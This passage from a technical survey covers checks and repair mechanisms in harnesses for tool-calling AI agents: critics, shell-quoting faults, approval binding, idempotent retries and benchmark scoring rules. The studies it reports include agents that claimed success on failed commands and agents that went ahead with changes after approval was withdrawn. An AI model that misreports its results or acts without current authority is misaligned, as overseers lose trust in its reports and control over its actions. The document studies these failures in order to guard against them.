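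If an action doesn't fit the required format, Sentry uses *hard repair*. The agent's model receives the invalid action, the recent history and the schema, and returns only a corrected action. The repair counts as successful if the environment accepts the corrected action.

If the action is valid, Sentry checks the last five steps for signs that the agent is stuck or that its reasoning doesn't match what it has observed. When Sentry finds a problem, it uses *soft repair*, which gives the agent a description of the problem and up to five lessons from similar cases. A lesson might be to broaden the search terms after several searches have found nothing. Sentry then monitors up to ten more steps and, if the agent recovers, saves what worked as a new lesson.

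Ji and colleagues tested Sentry with Qwen3.5-9B as both the agent and the checker.

| Benchmark | Measure | Agent alone | With Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Average reward, from 0 to 1 | 0.170 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld | Tests passed per task | 25.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | Bugs fixed | 20% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay (recorded websites) | Steps completed in order | 42.0% | 73.6% |

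Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone. Both kinds of repair contributed to the WebShop reward, which fell from 0.468 to 0.297 without hard repair and to 0.272 without soft repair. With a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, Sentry raised the reward from 0.192 to 0.531, so the gain isn't limited to very small models.

By Sentry's own assessment, agents recovered from 92.6% of invalid actions, 70.2% of reasoning errors and 64.0% of cases where they were stuck. But agents sometimes recover without help, so to measure the effect of soft repair, Ji and colleagues took 200 points at which Sentry would have intervened and continued each run both with and without the intervention. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with the intervention and 33.5% without it. The final score was higher with the intervention in 74 cases, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

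Soft repair can steer an agent away from an unproductive course, but it can't be relied on to prevent a mistaken refund, because the payment may have gone through before Sentry can detect whether its guidance worked. Write calls therefore still need a separate check before they run.

### Repairs that change a right action

The 25 cases with lower scores show that even a well-timed intervention can do harm. Unnecessary interventions are more harmful. When Ji and colleagues removed the test of whether the agent needed help, Sentry gave guidance at every scheduled point, and the WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 that the agent achieved alone.

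A recorded run with another system, AgentGuard, shows how this can happen. AgentGuard warns the agent when a page hasn't changed for several steps. The warning helped one agent break out of a search loop. In a later task, an agent had correctly selected a product's options, which also left the page unchanged. After the same warning, the agent left the page, lost its selections and bought the product without them.

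Keeping all of Sentry's lessons in the agent's context throughout the task caused similar problems. The WebShop reward was 0.296, compared with 0.364 when the agent saw only a few relevant lessons after a failure, so it is better to give advice about a failure when it occurs.

### Rejected actions and corrected retries

An agent may respond to a rejection by proposing the same action again. The prompt in *LogicGuard* (2025), a system for simulated robots, lists the actions that have failed or that a critic has blocked, and includes an instruction in capital letters not to repeat them. Code in the harness can enforce this more reliably by comparing each new action with the rejected ones.

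But a ban on repeating a rejected call should end when the reason for the rejection no longer applies. If the shop pays refunds only after an item reaches the warehouse, the harness may rightly reject a refund in the morning and allow an identical call in the afternoon, once the item has arrived. The ban also shouldn't cover calls that timed out, although the harness should check whether the first payment went through before it retries.

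The opposite mistake is to block a retry that the agent has corrected. Suppose a refund call fails because the amount is a string, and the agent tries again with a number. Given a history that includes the earlier error, a critic may reject the retry as a refund the shop doesn't allow. The feedback should therefore state whether the call had a syntax error or broke a domain rule, such as the refund period. The critic should evaluate a call afresh once its syntax is corrected, but a call that broke a domain rule should stay blocked until the facts change, because reformatting it makes no difference.

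Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used a test environment in which an agent can continue after a malformed call returns an error, but an action that is impossible in the current state ends the run. They compared a ReAct agent with an *actor and critic* loop, in which a second call to the same model reviews each proposed action and returns any it rejects with a reason. The tasks included assigning hospital beds and distributing work among servers.

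The critic didn't raise the success rate of any of the four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a smaller version of each), and GPT-4o's fell from 40% to 35%. On solvable tasks, impossible actions ended 66% of runs with a critic and 67% without one. The critic had the same history as the agent and couldn't look up the current state, so it had no new evidence. Each rejected proposal also used up one of the agent's limited steps, and the share of runs that ran out of steps rose from 0.6% to 15.0%. Newer models may be better critics, but without access to the current state they would still be missing the same facts.

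### Revision budgets and when to stop

The revision budget should be separate from the agent's task budget. Otherwise, as in the actor and critic loop, a checker that flags too many actions can leave the agent with too few steps to finish. TwinCheck allows one replacement per run, which limits the damage a faulty rule can do. When the agent revises from feedback, one or two revisions are a sensible starting point. A further attempt is worthwhile mainly if the agent has new information since the last one.

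The developer must also decide what happens when the budget runs out. JevAct and BlackSwan, described earlier, let the last proposal run. That is reasonable if the check often raises false alarms and a wrong action is easy to undo. For a large refund, the harness should refuse the call or pass it to a person.

The harness shouldn't rely on the agent to recognise that a task is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included tasks with no solution and told the agents how to report this. The models did so in only 32 of 360 runs, and in none of the 40 with a critic. They gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440 runs. If code can establish that no refund is possible, the harness should state this in its message and tell the agent to stop trying.

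If a missing fact is blocking the action, the harness may be able to get it by asking the user. A second rejection for the same reason is a good time to ask, provided the user knows the answer. The customer can say whether they want their money back or a new mug. They shouldn't have to say whether the shop has already paid, because the order record shows that. Their agreement also can't authorise a refund that the policy forbids.

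## Making sure the checked action is the one that runs

A refund can pass every check described so far and still be wrong by the time it runs. The software between the harness and the tool may alter the call, or someone may change the order after the harness has checked it.

### How a correct call changes on its way

Suppose the shop issues refunds through a command-line program, and the agent adds a note for a colleague:

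```
refund --order 4711 --amount 25.00 --note 'Also owed a $25 voucher'
```

A shell that reads this line once leaves the note unchanged, because single quotes protect the dollar sign. But some harnesses wrap the command in `bash -c "..."`, so two shells read it. Single quotes inside double quotes don't protect the dollar sign, so the first shell treats `$2` as a variable, which is empty. The note arrives as "Also owed a 5 voucher", and the program reports success.

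In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call each handover a *hop*. A shell command passes through five hops. The harness encodes the call, a wrapper adds its own text, a shell parses the result, and the operating system passes the arguments to the program, which parses them again. A hop may drop quotation marks, expand a symbol, split an argument or cut off a long command.

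To find out how often this happens, they took 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex had made for six developers at one company, all on Windows. They replayed the calls through the same path, with a stand-in at the end that reported what it received and executed nothing. Of the 11,982 calls with text that the path might alter, such as code or backslashes, 10.0% (about 2.5% of all calls) arrived with a different meaning. The most common fault in Claude Code's Bash tool was merging pairs of backslashes, and in 80.7% of those cases the wrong action ran without an error.

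Linux is much safer. When harnesses passed the command to the shell as a single argument, all of the roughly 167,000 calls arrived as written. Harnesses that typed commands into a terminal or escaped them again changed some of the commands.

In *QuoteBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of one extra shell by running the same model outputs with and without it on 56 tasks, most of which contain characters that shells treat specially. The extra shell lowered the success rate of all eight model configurations by 55 to 73 percentage points. Between 23% and 47% of the failed commands still reported success. These tasks are hard by design, so the production calls better show how often the problem occurs.

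### What a changed call costs

Yang and colleagues also built a benchmark, IEC-Bench, that keeps the task the same and varies the path. It has six paths. Two are references, one passing arguments directly as JSON and the other putting the command in a file. The other four reproduce ways in which real harnesses start a shell on Windows. Many of the tasks come in pairs that differ in one value, which contains risky characters in only one version. With only a shell tool, four models solved 38 to 46 of the 67 risky versions when the command was in a file. On the worst path, they solved 4 to 11. (A fair comparison of models therefore has to keep the path fixed.)

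In the production sessions, 306 valid commands failed with a parse error because the path to execution had changed them. Each time, the agent saw an error that seemed to be about its own text. It recovered 162 of the commands by retrying, gave up on 30 after further attempts and never retried the other 114. Each call that finally succeeded used 3.9 times as many tokens as one clean request.

An agent that acts on such an error will rewrite a correct call. In one test, models had to run a file called `test_app (v2) & more.py`. All 13 models that Yang and colleagues reached through an API quoted the name correctly, but the path removed the quotes and the command failed every time. In another test, the same models wrote correct commands to save a code change with a message that contained quotation marks. Only one of 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 of the failed runs the agent reported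 success.

Yang and colleagues propose a repair called INTACT, which sends the command through a channel that the faulty hop doesn't parse, such as a file or an encoded argument. If no such channel exists, INTACT refuses the call. They used INTACT to replay 173 failed runs that contained a changed call, keeping the agent's actions the same, and 137 succeeded. None of 187 failed runs without a changed call succeeded when replayed.

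Explaining the problem to the agent is less dependable. Showing two Qwen2.5 models the call as sent and as received made no significant difference on IEC-Bench. Stronger models can adapt if told about the hop in advance. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol about the extra shell, its success rate rose from 30.4% to 91.1%, though two of the eight configurations did not improve. Since INTACT adds a median of 4 milliseconds to a rerouted call in Claude Code, there's little reason to rely on the model instead. The shop can avoid most of these hops by passing the order number, amount and note to a function as separate values.

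### Approvals that go out of date

Suppose the harness checks order 4711 at 10:00 and asks a supervisor to approve the refund. A colleague refunds the order by phone at 10:10, and the supervisor approves the agent's refund at 10:20. The agent's proposed action hasn't changed and the approval is genuine, but running the action now would refund the customer twice.

Approvals become outdated faster in some environments than in others, so an expiry time alone is a crude safeguard. *Approved Too Late* (2026) replayed decisions in five simulated systems and found that, after the same delay, the share of verdicts that had changed ranged from 5.3% to 48.4% across the systems.

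Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, reports that two common agent frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, run an approved call without rereading the approval or the state of the environment. He also tested whether agents themselves notice when either has changed. The instructions allowed an agent to make a change only while the approval and a fact it depended on still held. While the agent was preparing the change, the owner withdrew the approval or altered the fact. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent made the change anyway.

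| Agent model | No signal | Status tool available | Notice sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 22 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 32 | 10 |

The first column makes the agents look more careless than they were, because without a signal their tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases and Sonnet in 9. A status tool helps only if the agent uses it, and GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in 34 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. A notice works better, but it can arrive too late, so the harness or the service still has to enforce the rule.

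### Binding the approval and checking it again

The first remedy is to approve one exact call in one state of the environment. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, store each approval with a fingerprint of the thing approved, the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the policy. For the refund, the record might contain:

```
call:            issue_refund(order_id="4711", amount=25.00, currency="EUR")
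order version:   7
policy version:  12
approval:        A-318, valid for one payment
```

If the agent changes the amount, the approval no longer applies. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design only by reconstructing such records from 271,035 past decisions, so there is no evidence yet of how it performs in a live approval system.

The second remedy is to check again at the *commit*, the point at which the change becomes permanent. A separate check just before the commit would leave a short gap, so the check and the change should be one operation. A database can do this with a conditional update:

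```sql
UPDATE orders
SET refund_reserved = 25.00, version = 8
WHERE id = '4711' AND version = 7;
```

The colleague's refund has already raised the version to 8, so the update matches no row and changes nothing. The harness contacts the payment provider only if the update succeeds. But a harmless edit, such as a new delivery note, also raises the version and blocks the refund. Comparing only the fields that matter avoids this, but the developer has to know which ones they are.

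The order's version doesn't show whether the supervisor has withdrawn the approval, so the harness has to check that too, and both checks have to be made on the same approval. Suppose one supervisor approved the refund at version 7, and another approved it at version 8 but then withdrew that approval. If the harness searches separately for an active approval and for an approval of version 8, it will find both, even though no active approval covers version 8.

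Santos-Grueiro's checker, CommitGate, requires a single approval to meet every condition. In tests with LangChain, it refused 28 writes that the unmodified framework carried out without authority. If approvals and orders are in different systems, the approval service can issue a short-lived permit for one payment, but the permit may stay valid until it expires, even if the supervisor changes their mind.

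### Retrying without paying twice

The standard protection against paying twice when a reply gets lost is an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with the request. A service that has already processed the key doesn't act on it again. After a timeout, the harness should go through these steps:

1. Look up whether the refund exists.
2. If it does, treat the call as successful.
3. If the answer is unclear, wait and look again.
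4. If the refund doesn't exist, retry with the same key.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* compared this procedure with immediate retries on two simulated office tasks. At the highest fault level, the share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other, though each figure comes from only 25 runs. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that did both, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking.

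The study computes its key from the agent, the type of action, the arguments and a time window. This could cause trouble in a shop, because two legitimate refunds for identical mugs might get the same key, and a retry after the window closes would get a new one. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead derive the key from the approval record, so each approved payment has exactly one key. The payment provider has to support such keys. If it doesn't, checking first whether the payment has already been made still prevents most duplicates, but two attempts at nearly the same moment can both go through.

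### Comparing the actual effect with the approved one

Even an unaltered, current call can do more than its text suggests. A database may contain a *trigger*, a rule that makes further changes automatically when a record changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, present EffectMatch, which checks the result before making it permanent:

1. The application lists the changes it approves, for the current state and for one execution.
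2. EffectMatch *stages* the operation, which means that it runs in a private copy or an open database transaction and remains reversible.
3. It collects every change within a defined part of the system, including those made by triggers.
4. If the changes match the list, it checks the approval and the staged result once more and commits. Otherwise it discards them.
5. It saves the decision, so that later steps don't start on the assumption that the operation succeeded.

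(*REVISE* (2026) likewise keeps an agent's effects staged until it has checked them against any later revisions of the task.)

In one test, a customer wanted to cancel whatever had not yet shipped. The phone had arrived but its case had not, so the approved result was to cancel the case and refund 35. Zhang and colleagues changed the refund in the staged result to 36. EffectMatch rejected the changed result, whereas a check that tested only whether the case was cancelled would have accepted it.

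The evaluation used twelve such business tasks and introduced four kinds of fault: a missing write, a repeated write, a wrong value and an unrequested change. In 39 of the 48 combinations of task and fault, the result was wrong. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three runs and committed all 36 fault-free runs. A simpler system that discarded changes only when a tool raised an error accepted every wrong result. In the other nine combinations, repeating the write did not change the final state, and EffectMatch correctly accepted the result.

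The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues had worked out the correct result of each task in advance, and any deviation counts as a mismatch. The expected changes are easy to list for a refund, but listing them for a vague request may be as hard as the task itself. If the list is wrong, EffectMatch will enforce the wrong result. In the trials with live agents, every agent reached the right result on its own, so the trials show only that EffectMatch can work alongside an agent.

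EffectMatch's protection also depends on which system makes the change. The shop can stage an update to its own database, but it usually can't stage a payment at an outside provider. For such a payment, EffectMatch can restrict the request beforehand and compare the result with it afterwards. If they differ, or if EffectMatch can't establish what happened, it stops the steps that depend on the payment, but it can't take the money back.

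### Saving through a graphical interface

Some agents have no database access and work by clicking through forms. Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, argues that checking a screenshot before every click is a mistake. False alarms compound over a task, as errors do. If each correct step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a 25-step task has a 72% chance of at least one. If only two of those steps save data, checking only those two lowers the chance to about 10%. A screenshot also can't show a record on another tab.

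Abrich's system, CommitJIT, therefore concentrates on the steps that save or send something. It compares the values with their sources and the applicable rules, writes a "pending" entry to a log, and lets the agent click "Save". Then it reads the result back from the screen, either by reopening the record or by using a separate session. If a value is wrong, the agent gets the difference and up to two chances to correct it. If the result remains uncertain, CommitJIT hands the task to a person.

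In the table, a silent error is a run that was accepted as finished even though it had failed or broken a rule. Each cell compares the agent alone with the agent using CommitJIT.

| Benchmark | Runs | Silent errors | Correct and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERPBench (business software) | 16 | 5 → 0 | 11 → 13 |
| HealthAdminBench, 26 tasks with two models | 52 | 32 → 1 | 20 → 6 |
| HealthAdminBench, all tasks, no clinic rules supplied | 135 | 44 → 24 | 9 → 5 |
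| MedHarnessBench (clinical work) | 12 | 11 → 0 | 1 → 0 |

The ERPBench result is the most encouraging, although a difference this small could be due to chance. On the healthcare tasks, much of CommitJIT's safety comes from declining to accept work. It accepted none of the 12 clinical runs because it can confirm that the agent saved a note but not that the medical judgement in it is right. On remote Windows desktops, where it had only a compressed video image, it saved nothing to the wrong record in 105 runs but stopped 40 of them unnecessarily.

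Abrich founded the company that sells the software, but he has also retracted one of its best results. The first version of the paper reported that after a crash, agents without CommitJIT created duplicate records in 10 of 16 runs with one model and 11 of 16 with another, while agents with it created none. The agents without CommitJIT couldn't read the text on the page, so they often couldn't see the record they had just saved. Once every agent could read the page, none created a duplicate in 32 runs. CommitJIT still needed fewer model calls, 100 compared with 280 for the agent alone.

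A log and a read-back should matter more when the page doesn't make clear what happened, for example if a save takes effect late or two agents work on the same job. Abrich has not yet tested those cases against an agent that can read the page.

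## Comparing calls with a reference: how normalisation rules change the score

A benchmark for tool calls gives a model a request and a set of tools, then compares the model's call with a *reference call* listed as correct. Two calls can look different and still do the same thing, so the scorer needs rules for which differences count. *Normalisation* rewrites both calls into a standard form before the comparison. The scorer will reject correct calls if the rules are too strict, and accept wrong ones, such as a call that would pay out the wrong amount, if they are too loose. Changing the rules can therefore raise a model's score or reverse the ranking of two models, even when every output stays the same.

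### Ways to compare two calls

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the Berkeley benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, includes a simple example. A user has a die that rolls a six 60% of the time and asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The reference call is:

`calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`

The strictest scorer compares raw strings. It rejects a call with an extra space, with `p=0.60` instead of `p=0.6`, or with the arguments in a different order, even though the function would return the same result.

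A scorer that compares *parsed structure* converts both calls to data before comparing them, so spacing and the order of named arguments don't affect the score. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) does this for calls in JSON. It reports separately whether the output parses and whether the whole parsed object equals the reference, so a reader can distinguish syntax errors from errors in content.

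Comparing *typed values* also uses the schema, which determines whether `20` and `"20"` are the same value or whether the second has the wrong type. If an argument has several correct values, the benchmark can give a *list of accepted answers*. It can also ask a language model to judge whether the two calls are equivalent.

Another option is to run the call and check its output, which *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) does after matching the function's name and arguments. Suppose a model counts the rolls that are not sixes and writes `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=15, p=0.4)`. This returns the same probability as the reference, about 0.13%, so the call passes a comparison of results but fails a comparison of arguments. For write calls, checking the returned text is not enough, because refunds for two different orders may both return "refund issued".

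Some scorers don't use a reference call. *RGFC* (2026) compares each argument with the user's request. A text argument must appear in the request, ignoring capitalisation, and a numeric argument must equal a number in it. This check can't confirm a refund amount that the agent took from the order record. One of the measures in *RGFC* leaves out arguments that can't be compared with anything in the request, such as a stock symbol that the model worked out from a company's name.

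### BFCL's rules for a single call

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) write in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that no standard benchmark existed before theirs, partly because it is hard to decide when a call is valid. They convert each call into an *abstract syntax tree*, which keeps the code's structure but drops spacing and punctuation, and compare its parts with the reference. The method works for thousands of functions because no tool has to run.

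The details are in the scoring code. Llama Stack, a Meta toolkit for building AI applications, adopted a copy of it in 2025. For a call written in Python, that copy applies these rules:

- The function's name must match exactly, and every required argument must be present.
- Every argument in the call must appear in both the schema and the reference.
- Each value must have the type that the schema declares. A whole number may stand in for a decimal one, but not the reverse, and text may not stand in for a number.
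- Each value must equal one of the accepted answers.
- The model may omit an optional argument only if its accepted answers include an empty string.

If the currency were optional in the refund tool, the reference might look like this:

```json
{"issue_refund": {"order_id": ["4711"],
                  "amount": [25.0],
                  "currency": ["EUR", ""]}}
```

A call passes with `currency="EUR"` or without a currency. It also passes with `currency=""`, because the empty string is among the accepted answers, although a real tool would probably reject it. If the tool had an optional `note` argument, a call with a harmless note would fail because this reference doesn't list one. `issue_refund("4711", 25.0, "EUR")` also fails, because the parser keeps only named arguments, so the required ones seem to be missing.

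The rule for text is much looser. Before comparing two strings, the code removes spaces and the characters `, . / - _ * ^`, lowercases the text and turns single quotes into double ones. According to a comment in the code, a model shouldn't lose points for writing "April 1 2024" instead of "April 1, 2024". But the rule also turns both "1/12/2024" and "11/2/2024" into "1122024", though they are different dates in either day-month order.

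When a request needs several calls, the answer must have the same number of calls as the reference, and each must match a different reference call. One wrong call fails the whole answer. The calls can be in any order, but the items of a list inside an argument must be in the same order as in the reference.

Even a scorer described as following these rules may apply different ones. *UniACE* (2026) uses a model judge prompted to follow BFCL's standards strictly, but the same prompt allows text in place of a whole number if the meaning is the same, and ignores capitalisation only in values that aren't identifiers. Llama Stack's copy enforces the type and ignores capitalisation in every string. The code therefore rejects `n="20"` in the dice example, which the judge may accept, and accepts the order code `ab4711` in place of `AB4711`, which the judge should reject. Two scores labelled BFCL may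 therefore not be comparable even if the judge follows its prompt correctly, and it can also make mistakes, as the judges that check pending actions do.

### Five versions of one refund

Suppose the shop's refund tool takes the amount as text and converts it to a decimal number itself. It accepts the currency codes `EUR` and `USD` only in capitals. The reference call is:

`issue_refund(order_id="4711", amount="25.00", currency="EUR")`

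Four scorers compare five calls with this reference. The raw-string scorer requires identical text. The structural scorer ignores argument order but requires identical values. The typed scorer also compares amounts as decimal numbers. The last scorer applies BFCL's rule for text.

| Call | What the tool does | Raw string | Parsed structure | Typed values | BFCL's text rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
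| Same as the reference | Pays 25 euros | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| `currency` comes first | Pays 25 euros | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| `amount="25.0"` | Pays 25 euros | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| `currency="eur"` | Returns an error | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| `amount="2500"` | Pays 2,500 euros | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| **Score** | 3 of 5 are correct | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

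The same five outputs score from 20% to 80%, depending on the normalisation rule. BFCL's text rule gives the highest score, and its results differ from the tool's most often, on three of the five calls. The rule removes punctuation, so "25.00" becomes "2500" and a refund a hundred times too large counts as correct. A refund of "-25.00" would also pass. Yet the rule rejects the harmless "25.0", which becomes "250". A benchmark designer could add "25" to the accepted answers to be fairer, but then "2.5" would match too.

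None of this happens if the schema declares the amount as a decimal number. BFCL's code then compares numbers, so it accepts 25 and 25.0 and rejects 2500 and any amount written as text. The text rule causes trouble where a tool stores numbers, dates or codes as strings. These five calls don't show how often that affects real BFCL scores. That depends on how many of its tasks have such arguments and how often models get them wrong.

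### Argument accuracy in Arabic

In *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) use narrower rules. They trained Fanar, an open Arabic model with 9 billion parameters, on tool-calling examples in English, Arabic or both. The tests come from two collections, Glaive and xLAM, and exist in both languages. A call counts as correct if the function's name and every argument match the reference after the scorer standardises capitals, extra spaces, dates and numbers on both sides. For example, "2024-01-15" matches "2024/01/15", and "John Smith" matches "john smith".

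| Test set | Right tool, trained on English | Whole call right, trained on English | Whole call right, trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaive, in Arabic | 99% | 69% | 78% |
| Glaive, in English | 99% | 90% | 88% |
| xLAM, in Arabic | 97% | 61% | 75% |
| xLAM, in English | 98% | 85% | 82% |

A test of tool choice alone would have missed nearly all of the difference between the languages. The scorer removes differences in the listed formats, so they can't explain much of it. Other superficial differences may remain. Arabic script has no capitals, so ignoring capitalisation helps only with Latin text. If a model writes "Cairo" where the reference has the city's Arabic name, the call counts as wrong, even if the tool would understand both. Ersoy and colleagues don't report scores without normalisation or sort the remaining errors by cause, so the size of either effect is unknown.

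### One set of predictions, two scores

A robot-navigation study shows how much the choice of rule can matter. In *PGN*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model that predicts the next move (forward, left, right or stop) from recent camera images. They compared its predictions with an expert's moves on 500 recorded routes, using two scores. The exact-string score requires the model's whole response to equal the expected command, while the normalised score extracts an action from the response and compares only that.

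| Version of the model | Exact string | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| V5 | 25.40% | 25.40% |
| V6 | 11.61% | 23.18% |
| V9 | 0.00% | 62.29% |

Xian and colleagues kept the raw file of 40,000 predictions for V6. About 4,640 of them are correct by exact string and about 9,270 after normalisation. Normalisation also changes how the three versions rank. V9 is far ahead after normalisation, but by exact string V5 is the best and V9 comes last with a score of zero, because it writes its reasoning before the action and its response therefore never equals the bare command.

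Normalisation shows that V6 named the right action twice as often as exact-string matching counted, but it doesn't show that V6 could navigate. Random choices among the four actions would be right 25% of the time. The robot also never carried out the predictions, so even V9's score doesn't measure how often the robot would reach its destination.

### Unequal clean-up in DisasterBench

The navigation study shows both scores side by side. A comparison is more misleading if researchers clean up one method's outputs more thoroughly than another's and report only the resulting scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own experiments and audited its effects in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*.

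Their benchmark, DisasterBench, asks a model to plan a response to a disaster with 26 tools for tasks such as mapping floods and assessing damage. A plan lists its steps in order. Each step names a tool, its inputs and any results it takes from earlier steps. Nobody runs the plans. A plan is correct only if every field of every step matches a reference that experts have validated. The audit uses 183 tasks and compares three ways of generating many plans for each:

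- *Independent sampling* gives the model the same prompt repeatedly.
- *Tree search* uses an existing search program, with only one of its five kinds of reasoning step switched on.
- *Multi-operator search* uses all five kinds, such as rephrasing the task or revising an answer, and can build on earlier attempts.

A program then discards invalid plans, such as those that name an unknown tool or use a result from a later step. Each system returns the remaining plan that the model produced most often.

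In early runs with GPT-4o mini, the tree methods seemed to produce far more invalid plans than independent sampling. But each method had its own clean-up software, and independent sampling had an extra step that the others lacked. Chen and colleagues applied one common set of rules to the same outputs:

| Method | Invalid plans, original clean-up | Invalid plans, common rules | Tasks right, original clean-up | Tasks right, common rules |
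|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2.0% | 0.9% | 117 | 117 |
| Tree search | 27.4% | 2.9% | 104 | 118 |
| Multi-operator search | 25.1% | 6.9% | 100 | 115 |

The last two columns count tasks on which the most frequent plan was correct when the program discarded nothing. With the original clean-up, independent sampling led by 13 and 17 tasks. With common rules, the three methods were within three tasks of each other.

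The original clean-up also made the validity check look more useful than it was, because the check was mostly making up for the missing clean-up. Discarding invalid plans before the vote originally appeared to gain 11 tasks for tree search and 9 for multi-operator search. Under the common rules, it gained none for tree search and 2 for multi-operator search.

### Which rewrites the audit allowed

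Chen and colleagues allowed a rewrite only if the model's plan and the fixed description of the tools together determine a single result. They switched off rewrites that delete or correct something the model decided.

| Rewrite | Allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put references to earlier results into one standard format | Yes | The reference still points to the same result |
| Rebuild the list of dependencies from the steps' inputs | Yes | The inputs show which earlier results a step uses |
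| Fill in an empty list of outputs | Yes | The tool's description fixes its outputs |
| Replace an invalid output name with the tool's only output | No | It corrects the model's choice |
| Keep only the first of several dependencies | No | It deletes part of the plan |
| Replace malformed inputs with an empty set | No | It deletes the inputs |

The rule about an invalid output name prevents a scorer from giving the model credit for a repair it didn't make. Software that ran the plan might stop with an error because the name doesn't exist, even if the tool has only one output and there is little doubt which one was meant.

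Rebuilding the dependencies is the most debatable of the permitted rewrites. If the model's list of dependencies contradicts the inputs, the scorer discards that list and uses the rebuilt one. Whether this is harmless depends on whether the software running the plan would follow the model's list or the inputs.

The main part of the audit covers 45,246 plans by GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5-9B. The permitted rewrites turned 1,612 of them (3.6%) from mismatches into exact matches and turned no exact match into a mismatch. With these rewrites, tree search with GPT-4o mini produced at least one correct plan on 153 tasks instead of 145, while independent sampling stayed at 139. The prohibited rewrites would have made almost no difference to these results. Correcting output names changed no exact match in the main comparison, and keeping only the first dependency changed the result of one vote. These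 rewrites are prohibited because they could hide errors in another set of outputs.

Even after these rewrites, the comparison rejects a plan that lists two independent steps in a different order from the reference. To see how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a plan marked wrong had won the vote although a correct one was available. Only three of the winning plans differed from the reference solely in the order of independent steps. The other 57 had real errors, 35 in the choice of tool and 22 in the flow of information between steps. GPT-6 Astra Pro assigned these labels, and three people confirmed them all. They saw the model's labels first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent labelling would be.

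Normalisation can't correct a faulty reference. In one task from an earlier run, the model converted a rainfall forecast before using it to predict flood depth. The benchmark's other references that use a rainfall forecast to predict flood depth include this conversion, but the reference for this task omits it, so the plan counted as wrong.

### A control that removed the advantage of tree search

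With common rules in place, tree search still found a correct plan on more tasks than independent sampling, 153 compared with 139. But this doesn't show that searching helped, because Chen and colleagues noticed that this version of tree search never used one plan to guide the next. Like independent sampling, it sent the same request 32 times, but with a different prompt.

As a control, they therefore reran independent sampling with the prompt from tree search. It found a correct plan on 154 tasks at practically the same cost. The result doesn't depend on normalisation. Without it, the control found correct plans on 148 tasks, tree search on 145, and independent sampling with its usual prompt on 139. With Qwen3.5-9B, the control found correct plans on 160 tasks, and two runs of tree search found them on 162 and 157.

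The prompt's effect is visible in one task, where the model had to create a sharper image of an area, then use it both to identify objects and to look for landslides. With the usual prompt, 25 of 32 plans gave the landslide tool the object tool's output instead of the image, which is valid in form but wrong. With the prompt from tree search, one of 32 independent plans contained this mistake, and 29 were correct.

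These counts measure whether at least one of about 32 plans was correct. The plan that won the vote was correct less often, on 131 tasks for tree search, 129 for the control and 121 for ordinary independent sampling. Differences of this size could be due to chance. In each of the eleven sets of plans in the audit, between 18 and 34 tasks had a correct plan that lost the vote. The validity check never discarded the last correct plan for a task, so it did not cause these losses.

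### A verifier that overturned more than it fixed

Chen and colleagues then tried to recover these lost plans. They gave GPT-4o the task, the tool descriptions and the three plans with the most votes, and asked it to choose the best plan, without showing it the vote counts or the reference.

In the first test, this verifier chose the correct plan in 90 of 181 cases (49.7%), compared with 36.5% for random choice. In each case, the winning plan was wrong and one of the other two was correct. Based on this test alone, the verifier would look useful.

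In practice, nobody knows in advance which votes are wrong. When Chen and colleagues used the verifier on all 1,105 cases with more than one valid plan, it fixed the same 90 errors, out of only 181 it could have fixed, but overturned 175 of the 638 correct choices (27%). The number of correct results fell from 1,141 to 1,056 out of 1,647. This loss fits the break-even formula for checks.

Restricting the verifier to close votes removed most of the harm but brought no reliable gain. The best limit added four correct results, but when Chen and colleagues chose limits on some runs and tested them on the others, they lost one correct result overall. A current model may choose better than GPT-4o, but a test of a newer verifier would still have to include the cases in which the vote was already right.

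### What a scorer may normalise

A scorer should ignore a difference between two calls only if the tool ignores it. For the refund tool in the five-call example, the scorer can ignore the order of the arguments and the final zero in "25.00", but not the decimal point or the capitals in the currency code. A developer can test a proposed rule by running both forms of a call in separate copies of the environment and comparing the resulting records. Each argument should have its own rules, because capitals may matter in an order code but not in a customer's email address.

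If the harness converts calls before running them, the scorer can apply the same conversion, preferably with the same code, because the tool receives the converted version. In the navigation study, the relevant score for V9 is 62.29% if the robot's software extracts the action the same way the scorer does, and zero if the robot accepts only a bare command.

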